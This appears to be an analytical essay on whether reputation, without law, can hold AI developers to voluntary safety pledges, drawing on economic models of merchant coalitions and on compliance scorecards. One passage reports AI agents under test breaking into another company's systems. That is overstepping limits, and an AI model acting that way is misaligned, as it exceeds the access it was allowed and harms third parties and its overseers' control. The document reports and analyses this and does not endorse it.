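# Whether Reputation Can Enforce AI Safety Norms Without Law

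## The safety pledges AI developers have signed and what stands behind them

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI. US President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia mainly sells AI chips, while the other five are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All six said they would monitor their models for dangerous behaviour and have outsiders check the monitoring. The Accord does not allow anyone to fine a company that fails to do this.

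Trump nonetheless called the agreement "morally binding" and gave a reason to expect it to hold. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and that the signatories are "really going to be policing each other". On this theory of enforcement, a company that breaks its word may lose staff, customers, investors, insurance cover and the goodwill of its rivals, and fear of those losses may keep it in line without a court. The theory could be true, but it depends on a good deal going right, and little in the text of the Accord supports it.

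### The Accord and its timetable

The signatories described four layers of controls and audits, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. At the bottom are the company's own controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and after release. The signatories singled out cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the danger of models breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the problems they find get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure management acts on them. Banks and manufacturers have long used this pattern.

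The Accord has almost no means of holding companies to their pledges. It contains no penalty and names no agency to supervise compliance. It has no rule on who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what a board committee must do when it learns of a serious problem. Nobody has to publish an audit. Since the government does not choose the auditors, each company presumably picks and pays its own. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objected that AI firms may define safety on their own terms. The governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the signatories never defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or proposed a way to measure them. This weakens enforcement by reputation, because people can hardly shun a company for breaking a rule if they cannot agree on what the rule requires.

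A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticizes the pact's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The official argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words because no conduct could ever prove them false. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. This reading is slightly too severe, because The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a closing line in which the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The companies have therefore made a promise, but nobody has yet specified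 what it requires them to do.

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and began to make the pledges more specific by setting dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

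These dates help a reputational scheme quite a lot, because before December nobody could have called a company late. After the deadline, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and readers could learn something from a refusal. Outsiders can expect to learn little more than the name, though, because none of the reported milestones concerns publication. An auditor could find serious faults and only the company would know.

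### The earlier promises

Most of the signatories had made earlier pledges. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September. They promised to test products internally and externally before release, invest in defences against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice, according to the law firm's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

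Five of the six companies in the Accord had therefore promised outside testing three years earlier. The repetition may mean that a norm is taking root, or that much of the first promise went unfulfilled. Researchers who scored the companies against their 2023 commitments did find large gaps. The former investment-committee official considers the Accord the less detailed of the two documents, though three years of practice would ideally have made it more detailed.

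The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on paper than either White House pledge. xAI joined this time, as did companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish which risks it would treat as intolerable, how it would test for them and what safeguards it would apply. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its stated limit. Each company set its own limit, and no government was responsible for enforcing the commitments.

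The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are a developer's own rules on which tests and safeguards must precede further training or release. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within the year. The developer decides in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, training or release must wait until certain protections are in place. These frameworks are more precise than the Accord, and outsiders can sometimes catch a company departing from its own. Their obvious weakness is that the company bound by the rules can rewrite them, and several companies have loosened theirs.

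### Norms, sanctions and the law that already exists

All these documents are based on safety norms, which are shared rules, written or unwritten, about how dangerous technology should be developed, tested or released. One such norm is that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Researchers held this norm before any company signed a pledge, and a company can violate it without having signed one.

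Formal enforcement means penalties from a court, regulator or treaty body with the legal power to impose them. A reputational sanction is a loss that someone suffers because others learn of a breach and choose to deal with them less or on worse terms, as when an engineer turns down a job offer or an insurer raises a premium. Bad publicity alone does not qualify. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry quoted in Nautilus, summarised the Accord in a few lines ending in "Trust us", and many people enjoyed the joke. The signatories lose nothing from it unless it changes how a customer or a recruit behaves.

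Some jurisdictions already have legally enforceable rules for AI. In the European Union, the AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance* reported that most leading developers had committed to it, that xAI accepted only the safety chapter and that Meta refused, though the Act still binds Meta. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general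 can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In September 2026 California also passed a law on audit standards, which The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes as a first. New York's RAISE Act will impose duties similar to those in California's transparency act from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed binding rules on AI. Congress has passed no equivalent. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an impasse there and a president who opposes federal legislation. Even the federal review of new models before release, which Trump ordered in June 2026, is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The "absence of law" therefore means only that no treaty and no American federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier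 models and punishes developers for ignoring them. The state laws on frontier developers mostly require a company to publish its safety rules and follow them, and let the company decide how strict those rules should be.

### Who would do the policing

For reputation to enforce the pledges where nothing else does, someone has to judge how well developers keep them. Few of the millions of customers and investors could tell a careful safety test from a careless one. The people who can are a small community of experts: safety researchers at the companies, universities and non-profits; evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities; executives who decide on releases; and funders who pay for much of the independent work.

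The best available count of AI safety workers comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed the organisations in the field, estimated the staff of each, and counted about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, some 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. The figure is rough and already dated, and a count by organisation misses people who do safety work under another job title. Even three times that number would be tiny beside the industry whose conduct these people are supposed to judge. The executives are fewer still. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, nearly two dozen attended the White House lunch that produced the Accord, including the heads of most of the major companies.

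Members of this community know a good deal about one another's conduct, and news of who cut corners spreads easily among them. They move among a small set of companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do unaided, work with several competing developers and can compare how each one treats them. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, has long supplied a large share of the charitable money. Researchers read the same forums, go to the same workshops and ask former colleagues about a company before they join it.

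The tight network that helps its members learn about a breach may also lead outsiders to dismiss their judgment. Eastland reports ties between many safety reviewers and effective altruism, a movement whose adherents try to calculate how to do the most good and often favour slower AI development. Trump administration officials distrusted the evaluators for that reason, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A developer that cares mainly about what Washington or its shareholders think could lose the respect of all 1,100 people in the network and carry on much as before.

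### Five steps from breach to cost

Every reputational sanction, whoever imposes it, needs the same five things to happen:

1. Someone sees the breach.
2. They attribute it to the right company or person.
3. They tell others.
4. Those others act on what they have heard.
5. The cost reaches whoever made the decision.

The biggest AI safety incident of 2026 shows how each step can be delayed or fail. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely source, so for several days the public knew about the break-in but not who was responsible.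 Duball cites a New York Times report of 29 September, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the attack. Outsiders who might have used that information got it most of a year after insiders did.

Nautilus notes that a legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the attack on the day of the Accord. The lawsuit relies on a computer-fraud statute, so it is an attempt at formal enforcement rather than enforcement through reputation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord at the White House that same day, and his attendance gives no sign that peers penalized OpenAI's leaders. The incident may still have hurt the company in less visible ways, for instance in hiring.

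A little arithmetic brings out why the length of the chain matters. Call the developer's gain from a breach *G*, its loss if the sanction arrives *L*, and the chance that all five steps succeed *p*. A developer that simply weighs costs and benefits will hold back only if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If each step succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, then *p* is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, and the loss has to be about three times the gain to deter anyone. If each step succeeds only half the time, *p* falls to about 0.03 and the loss has to be 32 times the gain. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In practice the steps are also not independent. A spectacular accident is easy to see, and people also talk about it and act on it, so *p* is higher for such accidents than the multiplication suggests. For a quiet breach, such as a company skipping a safety test when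 nothing then goes wrong, *p* may well be lower.

A regulator also has to learn of a breach and identify the company responsible. But it can demand documents, and once it has them, a single office can impose the penalty. A reputational sanction requires many people to decide separately not to deal with the offender, and each of them gives something up by doing so.

### Three claims about reputation

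People who argue over pledges like the Accord often talk past one another because they are defending different claims.

The weakest claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that reputation has some effect on what developers do. Companies publish safety frameworks that no law required at the time, and they would not do so if nobody's opinion mattered. Nautilus reports that, in the week of the Accord, OpenAI cited safety concerns in announcing that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Concern for its reputation, fear of lawsuits, and honest worry about the model may each have played a part, and an outsider cannot easily separate these motives.

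A stronger claim is that reputation complements law. Legislators can adopt a norm that companies already accept, and the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to National Law Review, the Accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as a restraint. Law can also strengthen reputation. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before its sale of shares to the public. An investor who values a company less after a safety failure is partly predicting what a court will do, so some of the apparent market penalty would disappear without the courts.

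The strongest claim is that reputation can replace law because colleagues, recruits, customers, investors, insurers and rivals impose losses so certain and so heavy that a statute or treaty would add little. Trump's remark about companies policing each other comes close to this. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, takes the opposite view that liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers are the only way to reduce the harm, since the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

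This third claim is the one in dispute, and evidence for the other two does not establish it. A company might improve its testing because it fears embarrassment and still release a dangerous model when a rival is a month ahead. To replace law, reputation would have to deter companies at that moment, when they gain most from breaking the norm. It would also have to deter breaches that injure people who have never bought anything from the company and so cannot take their business elsewhere. And it would have to restrain the developer that cares least about its standing, because that developer could release the kind of model the others had held back.

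## How a community can punish a breach without a court

A company tempted to break a norm can weigh what it gains now against what it may lose later. Economists have worked out when the later losses are big enough to stop it, mostly by studying merchants, who have long had to trust people they could not sue. Much of their reasoning applies to AI developers, but those merchants were punishing theft from one another, while AI safety norms are meant to prevent danger to outsiders.

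### The compliance condition

Suppose a member of a community earns *v* in each period, say a year, from dealing with the others. It can gain an extra *G* by breaking a norm once. With probability *p*, the others see the breach and attribute it to the right member. They then cut its earnings by a share *s* in every later period. The member gives the next period a weight of δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, 100 next year counts as much as 90 now. Impatience lowers δ, as does a real chance of being out of business by next year.

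Earnings of *v* in every future period, starting with the next one, are worth *v*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to *v*δ/(1−δ). The member therefore keeps the norm if

*G* ≤ *p* × *s* × *v* × δ/(1−δ).

This is the earlier comparison of gain and expected loss, with the loss split into its parts. Here *p* covers only whether someone sees the breach and attributes it, while *s* includes whether others hear about it, act on it and penalize the right person.

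Whether a breach is profitable depends heavily on the chance of being caught and on δ, as an invented example shows. Let *v* be 100 and δ be 0.9, so that future earnings are worth 900. If the community would take away a fifth of those earnings, an offender that is caught loses 180. With a 0.5 chance of being caught, the expected loss is 90, which outweighs a gain of 60. If the chance falls to 0.3, the expected loss is only 54 and the breach is profitable. It is also profitable if the chance stays at 0.5 but δ falls to 0.8, because future earnings are then worth 400 and the expected loss is 40. A company that thinks the next two years will decide who survives in its industry may have a δ well below 0.8, which is one reason economists who model AI races expect competition to weaken restraint.

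The formula also assumes the best case for reputation, in which punishment begins in the next period and never ends. If the news takes four more years to spread, the deterrent falls from 90 to 59, which is just too little to prevent the breach. If people punish promptly but forgive after four years, the deterrent is 31.

The condition does not include harm to outsiders. If the five quantities are the same, it gives the same result for a breach that hurts nobody and one that could kill a million people. A legislature, by contrast, can set a larger fine for a more dangerous breach. Harm can still affect the condition indirectly, because a disaster is hard to hide, which raises *p*, and because some customers and employees care about strangers, which raises *s*. How much companies lose when they injure strangers is an empirical question.

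The value of *s* also depends on who joins in the punishment. Suppose a trader has twenty equally good customers and cheats one of them. If only the victim stops buying, *s* is 0.05 and the expected loss in the first example falls to 22.5. If all twenty stop, *s* is 1 and the expected loss is 450. Economists call it multilateral punishment when members whom the cheater did not harm also sanction him. It deters cheating far more strongly, but it requires nineteen customers to give up a supplier who has not cheated them.

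### Why uninjured merchants refused a cheat

The best-known attempt to explain why they would do so concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Muslim Sicily and Spain who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know them mainly from letters in the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded writings in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Fustat who sent pepper to Palermo needed an agent there to sell it. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

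The law often gave medieval merchants no remedy when an agent cheated them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Avner Greif cites a case from 1095 in which an agent reported losing 50 of the 70 dinars he had received. The merchant was certain that the agent had cheated him but could not sue. The missing money would have supported a middle-class family for well over a year.

Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved the problem by forming a coalition in which an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of all of them. His model has more agents than merchants, so some agents are always looking for work. In each period, a merchant offers his agent a wage. An honest agent gets the wage, while a dishonest one takes the merchant's capital, which is worth more than the wage, and leaves him with nothing.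 The merchant then decides whether to keep the agent, although chance events, such as a shift in trade routes or the merchant's bankruptcy, may separate them anyway. Every merchant dismisses an agent who cheats him and never hires one who has cheated any merchant.

The wage has to be high enough that an agent does better by staying honest than by cheating once and never working for the group again. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, gives the general formula. It becomes simple if an unemployed agent earns nothing. Write α for the one-off gain from cheating, τ for the chance of a forced separation in any period, and *h* for the chance that an unemployed agent finds a new post. The lowest wage that keeps an agent honest is

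*W* = α × [1 − δ(1−τ) − δτ*H*], where *H* = *h*/(1 − δ(1−*h*)).

*H* is close to 1 for someone who finds work quickly and 0 for someone who never will. Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating (α), the discount factor is 0.9 (δ), and an honest agent has a 0.2 chance of losing his post each period (τ). An agent with a clean record and an even chance of finding a new post each period needs a wage of about 12 to stay honest. A known cheat needs 28 because nobody else will hire him, which makes his *H* 0.

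A merchant whom the cheat never harmed still turns him away because it would cost 28, rather than 12, to keep him honest. The cheat has less to lose by cheating again, since he has no other job to protect. The merchant can refuse him without being angry, feeling loyal to the victim, or thinking that the man is dishonest by nature.

This reasoning depends on forced separations. If posts never ended by accident, both wages would be 10, and a merchant would not care which agent he hired. It also depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they expect everyone to overlook the offence, the cheat can find a new post as easily as anyone else, his wage falls to 12, and it makes sense to overlook the offence. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, calls this expectation "individualistic" and the expectation that everyone will punish the cheat "collectivist". He thinks the merchants of Genoa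 held the first and the Maghribis the second.

This kind of punishment probably does not carry over to AI safety. A Maghribi merchant refused to hire a cheat to protect his own pepper. A bank that buys a language model has no such stake in whether the developer skipped a biosecurity test, because the people in danger are strangers to both companies. The bank might reason that a company that breaks its public promises will also break its private ones. But that is a guess about the company's character, which Greif's merchants did not need to make, and years of good service to the bank would be evidence against it.

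Harbord also found a problem within the model. He asked why a cheated merchant would dismiss his agent. In the model, the merchant learns nothing new about the agent from the theft, and finding a replacement takes time and money. If other merchants cannot see what happened, the merchant does better to keep the agent and say nothing. Agents can work this out, so they cheat, and the arrangement collapses.

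Harbord's solution follows the Maghribis' actual practice of shunning a cheat only until he had compensated his victim. The compensation must be at least as large as the gain from cheating, to remove the incentive to cheat, but smaller than the agent's loss from permanent unemployment, so that he chooses to pay it. Temporary exclusion also handles mistaken accusations better. Under permanent exclusion, wrongly accused agents can never return, and cooperation breaks down once too few agents have clean records. Compensation gives merchants a reason to make false accusations, but Harbord suggests that the Maghribis discouraged this by letting anyone cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating.

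A skipped safety test usually leaves no victim to compensate, so AI developers and their critics would need to agree on another way to make amends, such as running the test late and publishing the result. Without one, a developer with a bad reputation has little reason to improve, and the people shunning it have no obvious point at which to stop.

### What the Maghribi letters can prove

Economists came to treat the Maghribis as the standard proof that trade can flourish without courts, and the World Bank opened its World Development Report for 2002 with them. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argued that the evidence did not support this view. They pointed out that the Maghribis registered partnerships in Jewish courts, sued one another there, and sometimes turned to Muslim judges as well. They also did business with Muslims, whom a Maghribi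 boycott could not have disciplined. News moved too slowly for a boycott to work. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also often dismissed damaging reports as the work of liars and competitors.

Edwards and Ogilvie then examined the five cases Greif had offered as direct evidence of a coalition. In the most famous, Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained in a letter in 1055 that people were accusing him of consuming a Maghribi's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him. Edwards and Ogilvie found that the letter mentioned the rumour in only three cities, all within 315 miles, and named just one correspondent who had stopped writing. Within four years that man was doing business with Abun again. They considered this ordinary gossip among close associates, which merchants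 everywhere use.

In his reply, Greif argued that his critics had misread a word for a meeting place as meaning a court of law, and he cited another letter in which Abun wrote that no one "in these lands" would become his partner. By Greif's count, at most six of the 745 documents in the main published collection are court papers from disputes between merchants and their agents, and the sources his critics had used contained at least 550 Maghribi partners and agents but no more than ten Muslim ones. The courts were also weak. One trader spent about ten years trying to get accounts or money from a partner who kept eluding him, and sued only when he heard which city the man was in.

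Another of the five cases is harder to dismiss as gossip. A merchant in Fustat, Ya'qub, accused his agent in Tunisia, Yahya, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After repeated appeals to the court failed, he made another in which he threatened to expose Yahya "to the communities of Israel in east and west". People who owed Yahya money then refused to pay him. Greif argued that they were punishing a wrong done to someone else, as the coalition theory predicts. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the hostility concerned a separate debt claim and that the withheld money belonged to the estate of Yahya's father. Either way, Ya'qub was using both the court and the threat of publicity.

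Greif has the better argument about the numbers, but they can't settle the dispute because, as he says himself, a court that deters people well may leave very few cases behind. His critics have also moved closer to his view. The journal version of their article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, still calls his claim untenable but accepts that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements informally. Greif has always accepted that the Maghribis had courts, and he thinks those courts helped reputation to work by making misconduct public, clarifying what counted as misconduct and dealing with simple debts. The two sides still disagree about how far punishment spread beyond the victim's own circle. The most celebrated example of enforcement by reputation comes from a community that had courts and used them, which should discourage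 anyone hoping to show that reputation can replace law.

### Strangers, record-keepers and diamond dealers

The Maghribis could write letters to find out about an agent. Michihiro Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, asked whether people who meet at random and know nothing about each other's past could still keep one another honest. In principle they can, through a kind of contagion. A person who gets cheated starts cheating everyone he meets, each of his victims does the same, and eventually nobody cooperates. Someone who foresees this may decide not to cheat in the first place. But the contagion punishes the innocent along with the guilty, and a single mistake can end cooperation for everyone. In a large population, the collapse may also take so long to reach the person who caused it that he no longer cares.

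Kandori also shows, more hopefully, that people can do better with surprisingly little information. Suppose everyone carries a visible label, either "innocent" or "guilty". Anyone who breaks the norm becomes guilty for a fixed time, and people who meet a guilty person punish him without losing their own innocent label. Cooperation can then survive in a population of any size, because nobody needs to know a stranger's full history.

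Someone has to assign the labels. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a private judge at the medieval trade fairs of Champagne who had no power to seize anyone's goods. Before making a deal, a trader can pay the judge a small fee to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment on record. If the other party then cheats him, he can complain to the judge, who may award damages. The judge records any cheat who refuses to pay, and the next trader who asks about that cheat will trade with someone else. Cheats therefore pay the damages, because a clean record is worth more to them.

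Only a trader who paid for the check may complain afterwards. Without that rule, each trader would skip the fee and hope that others paid to maintain the record. The auditors in the White House Accord do not yet do the judge's job, because outsiders cannot ask them what they found.

New York's diamond trade came close to such a system. Lisa Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, described how members of the Diamond Dealers Club made valuable deals on a handshake and agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators. The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If he did not, the club posted his name where other dealers would see it and informed diamond exchanges abroad. A dealer could hardly work after that, since he depended on colleagues for credit and stones to sell. In the compliance condition, both *p* and *s* were close to 1.

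Even the diamond dealers had some legal backing, because a New York court could enforce an arbitrator's award. Breaches in their trade were also easier to punish than breaches of AI safety norms, because an unpaid bill is simple to prove and the person owed the money has good reason to complain. In AI safety, experts can argue for months about whether a developer tested a model properly, and the developer's customers may never learn that the testing was in question.

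### Why size matters

Reputation works best in small groups. Avinash Dixit's *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) shows why it can fail as they grow. In his model, traders are spread around a circle. A trader gains more by dealing with someone far away, who has different goods to offer, but news of cheating is less likely to travel that far. Everyone can be honest with everyone else when the circle is small, but beyond a certain size traders stay honest only with their neighbours.

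As the circle of traders keeps growing, the neighbourhood in which they deal honestly gets smaller. A trader in a large world will probably do his future business with people who haven't heard how he treated his neighbour, so he has less reason to treat the neighbour well. Courts could enforce honesty instead, but they are expensive, and only a large community gains enough from them to justify the cost. Dixit concluded that medium-sized communities do worst, because they are too big to rely on gossip but still too small for courts to be worthwhile.

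The number of people may matter less than how they are connected. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) re-examined the Maghribis using more than 200 of their letters and argued that they formed a "small-world" network. Such a network consists of tight clusters joined by a few people with contacts in several of them, so news can cross a large population in a few steps. She concludes that such networks can support trade among many people over long distances with little or no help from public law.

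The AI safety community seems small enough by either standard. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time workers, only twice the number of Maghribi partners and agents in the letters that Greif and his critics disputed. But most of a developer's money comes from outside that community. In Dixit's terms, the developer's next trading partner is usually on the far side of the circle. Members of the community can raise the chance that somebody notices a breach, but people who have never met them largely determine how much revenue the developer loses.

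### Leaving the punishment to others

Even when everyone has heard about a breach, each person may prefer that someone else punish it. Economists call this second-order free-riding, to distinguish it from the ordinary free-riding of breaking the norm while others keep it.

Suppose 100 engineers could each refuse to work for a reckless developer. Each refusal costs the engineer 10 in lost pay and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the 100. If all of them refuse, each gains 100 in safety and loses 10 in pay, for a net gain of 90. But an engineer deciding alone would lose 10 to gain 1, so each takes the job. As a result, *s* falls to zero and the norm fails, even though everyone wanted it to hold.

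Medieval merchants could embargo a city if its ruler seized foreign merchants' goods or failed to protect them from robbers. But a ruler who had lost most of his foreign trade had good reason to treat the remaining merchants well. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds therefore had to punish members who broke an embargo, since otherwise merchants would gain most by visiting a city while others stayed away. Similarly, a developer that many researchers shun can offer more to those who are still willing to join.

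Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the guilds could have managed without this internal discipline. The historical evidence suggests that merchants boycotted a city only when it refused to compensate them for their losses. They show that if the guild demands compensation, and the boycott ends when the city pays, joining can be in each merchant's own interest. The guild then mainly has to spread the news, but it must also be able to restrict its membership, and the city must be able to tell members from other traders. The public that AI developers are supposed to fear has no such defined membership.

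Another answer is to punish those who fail to punish. Under Kandori's labels, a person who fails to punish a guilty partner can become guilty himself. This works well in theory, but Harbord excludes such strategies from his model as historically implausible, and notes the economist Herbert Gintis's claim that small-scale societies offer no examples of them. The rule would also be strange for AI, because researchers would have to shun a colleague for joining a company that had broken a pledge, then shun anyone who failed to shun him, and so on.

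People are not always as calculating as these models assume. In laboratory experiments that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), many uninvolved observers gave up some of their own money to punish a person who had treated someone else unfairly. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory. But the observers gave up only small sums, while an engineer who turns down a job at a frontier developer may give up a large part of a career's earnings.

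The most dependable way to punish a breach may be to ensure that people lose little by refusing to deal with the offender. In Greif's model, a merchant who turns away a cheat loses nothing, because he can hire an honest agent for less. An engineer with equally good offers from two developers can also reject the less careful one without loss, as can a customer choosing between two equally good models. This reliance on equal alternatives is a serious limitation, because a developer may break a safety norm in order to build a model that has no equal. Customers would then lose the most by refusing it, just when punishment was most needed.

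### Conditions that evidence can test

The quantities in the compliance condition are multiplied together, so a high value for one cannot make up for another that is close to zero. For example, a community that detects every breach but never punishes one will not deter anyone. The theory therefore predicts that reputation will hold a developer to a safety norm only where all of the following checkable conditions are met.

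1. Outsiders learn about breaches that cause no accident, and learn about them within months rather than years. If breaches come to light mainly through disasters and lawsuits, then *p* is low for the quiet ones.
2. The people who object to a breach control something the developer needs. Its revenue, hiring, funding or insurance should get measurably worse afterwards.
3. Refusing to deal with an offender costs little or brings a private benefit. Sanctions should come mostly from people who have a good alternative or who fear that the developer will harm them next.
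4. The developer expects to need these people for years. Its compliance should weaken when a rival is about to overtake it or when it is running out of money.
5. Offenders can make amends. A developer that corrects a breach should recover faster than one that ignores the complaints, since otherwise it has no reason to correct anything.
6. The people at risk are also people the developer deals with. Companies should lose much less for endangering strangers than for endangering their own customers, and evidence that they lose just as much would count heavily against the theory.

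## How a breach becomes known

When a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, outsiders see no sign of it. Customers see only the finished model, and rivals see little more. The breach can become known only through the company itself, someone the breach injured, an assessor the company has let in, a reporter with a source, or a researcher who compares companies' published records. Companies can withhold or shape most of this information. They have the least control over what victims say, and the best-known AI safety breach of 2026 became public because there was a victim.

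### What companies publish about their own conduct

A developer knows far more about its own safety work than anyone else. Apart from the reports that California and the European Union now require, it decides how much to disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how much an outsider can learn from what companies choose to publish. They looked at the 2023 White House commitments, which Apple joined in July 2024 as the sixteenth signatory.

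The paper broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

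Two members of the research team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, judging whether each company had shown that it kept its word. Using the same scoring rules, they agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Customers who only glance at a company's safety page will presumably judge this less reliably.

The average score was about 52%, varying slightly between versions of the paper. OpenAI scored 83%, as did Anthropic and Microsoft in the detailed results. Google followed with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the Accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, while xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Companies did best on promises that took little effort to keep. All sixteen earned a point for belonging to a government-organised consortium where members can share information,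 but only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government.

The companies scored worst on their commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The average score was 17%, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Only Anthropic had described a programme to detect disloyal insiders, although every company had promised to invest in one.

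A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company guarded its weights, not that it left them unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and some of the eleven companies hardly develop models at all. The scores can also overstate what companies did. Companies that made no images or audio automatically earned points for watermarking, and Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting child exploitation.

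A company that says little about its security may still be careful, because a detailed account of how it guards its weights would also help a thief. Without that risk, careful companies would describe their security to improve their standing, and everyone could assume the worst of the rest. But the risk only partly excuses silence, because for each of the security indicators at least one company published enough to earn the point.

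Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what it did to meet each part. Failing to publish would then itself be a breach, and would be easy to prove. The Accord's timetable has no such deadline.

### What outside scorecards can see

The closest recent counterpart to that study is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, gathered public documents, benchmark results and answers to a company survey up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence. Anthropic came first with a C+. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports Anthropic's score as 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind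 at 2.01. xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

Readers cannot use the index to judge whether companies have improved since the earlier study, because its reviewers judged the quality of safety practices rather than counting kept promises. The institute also keeps each one's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

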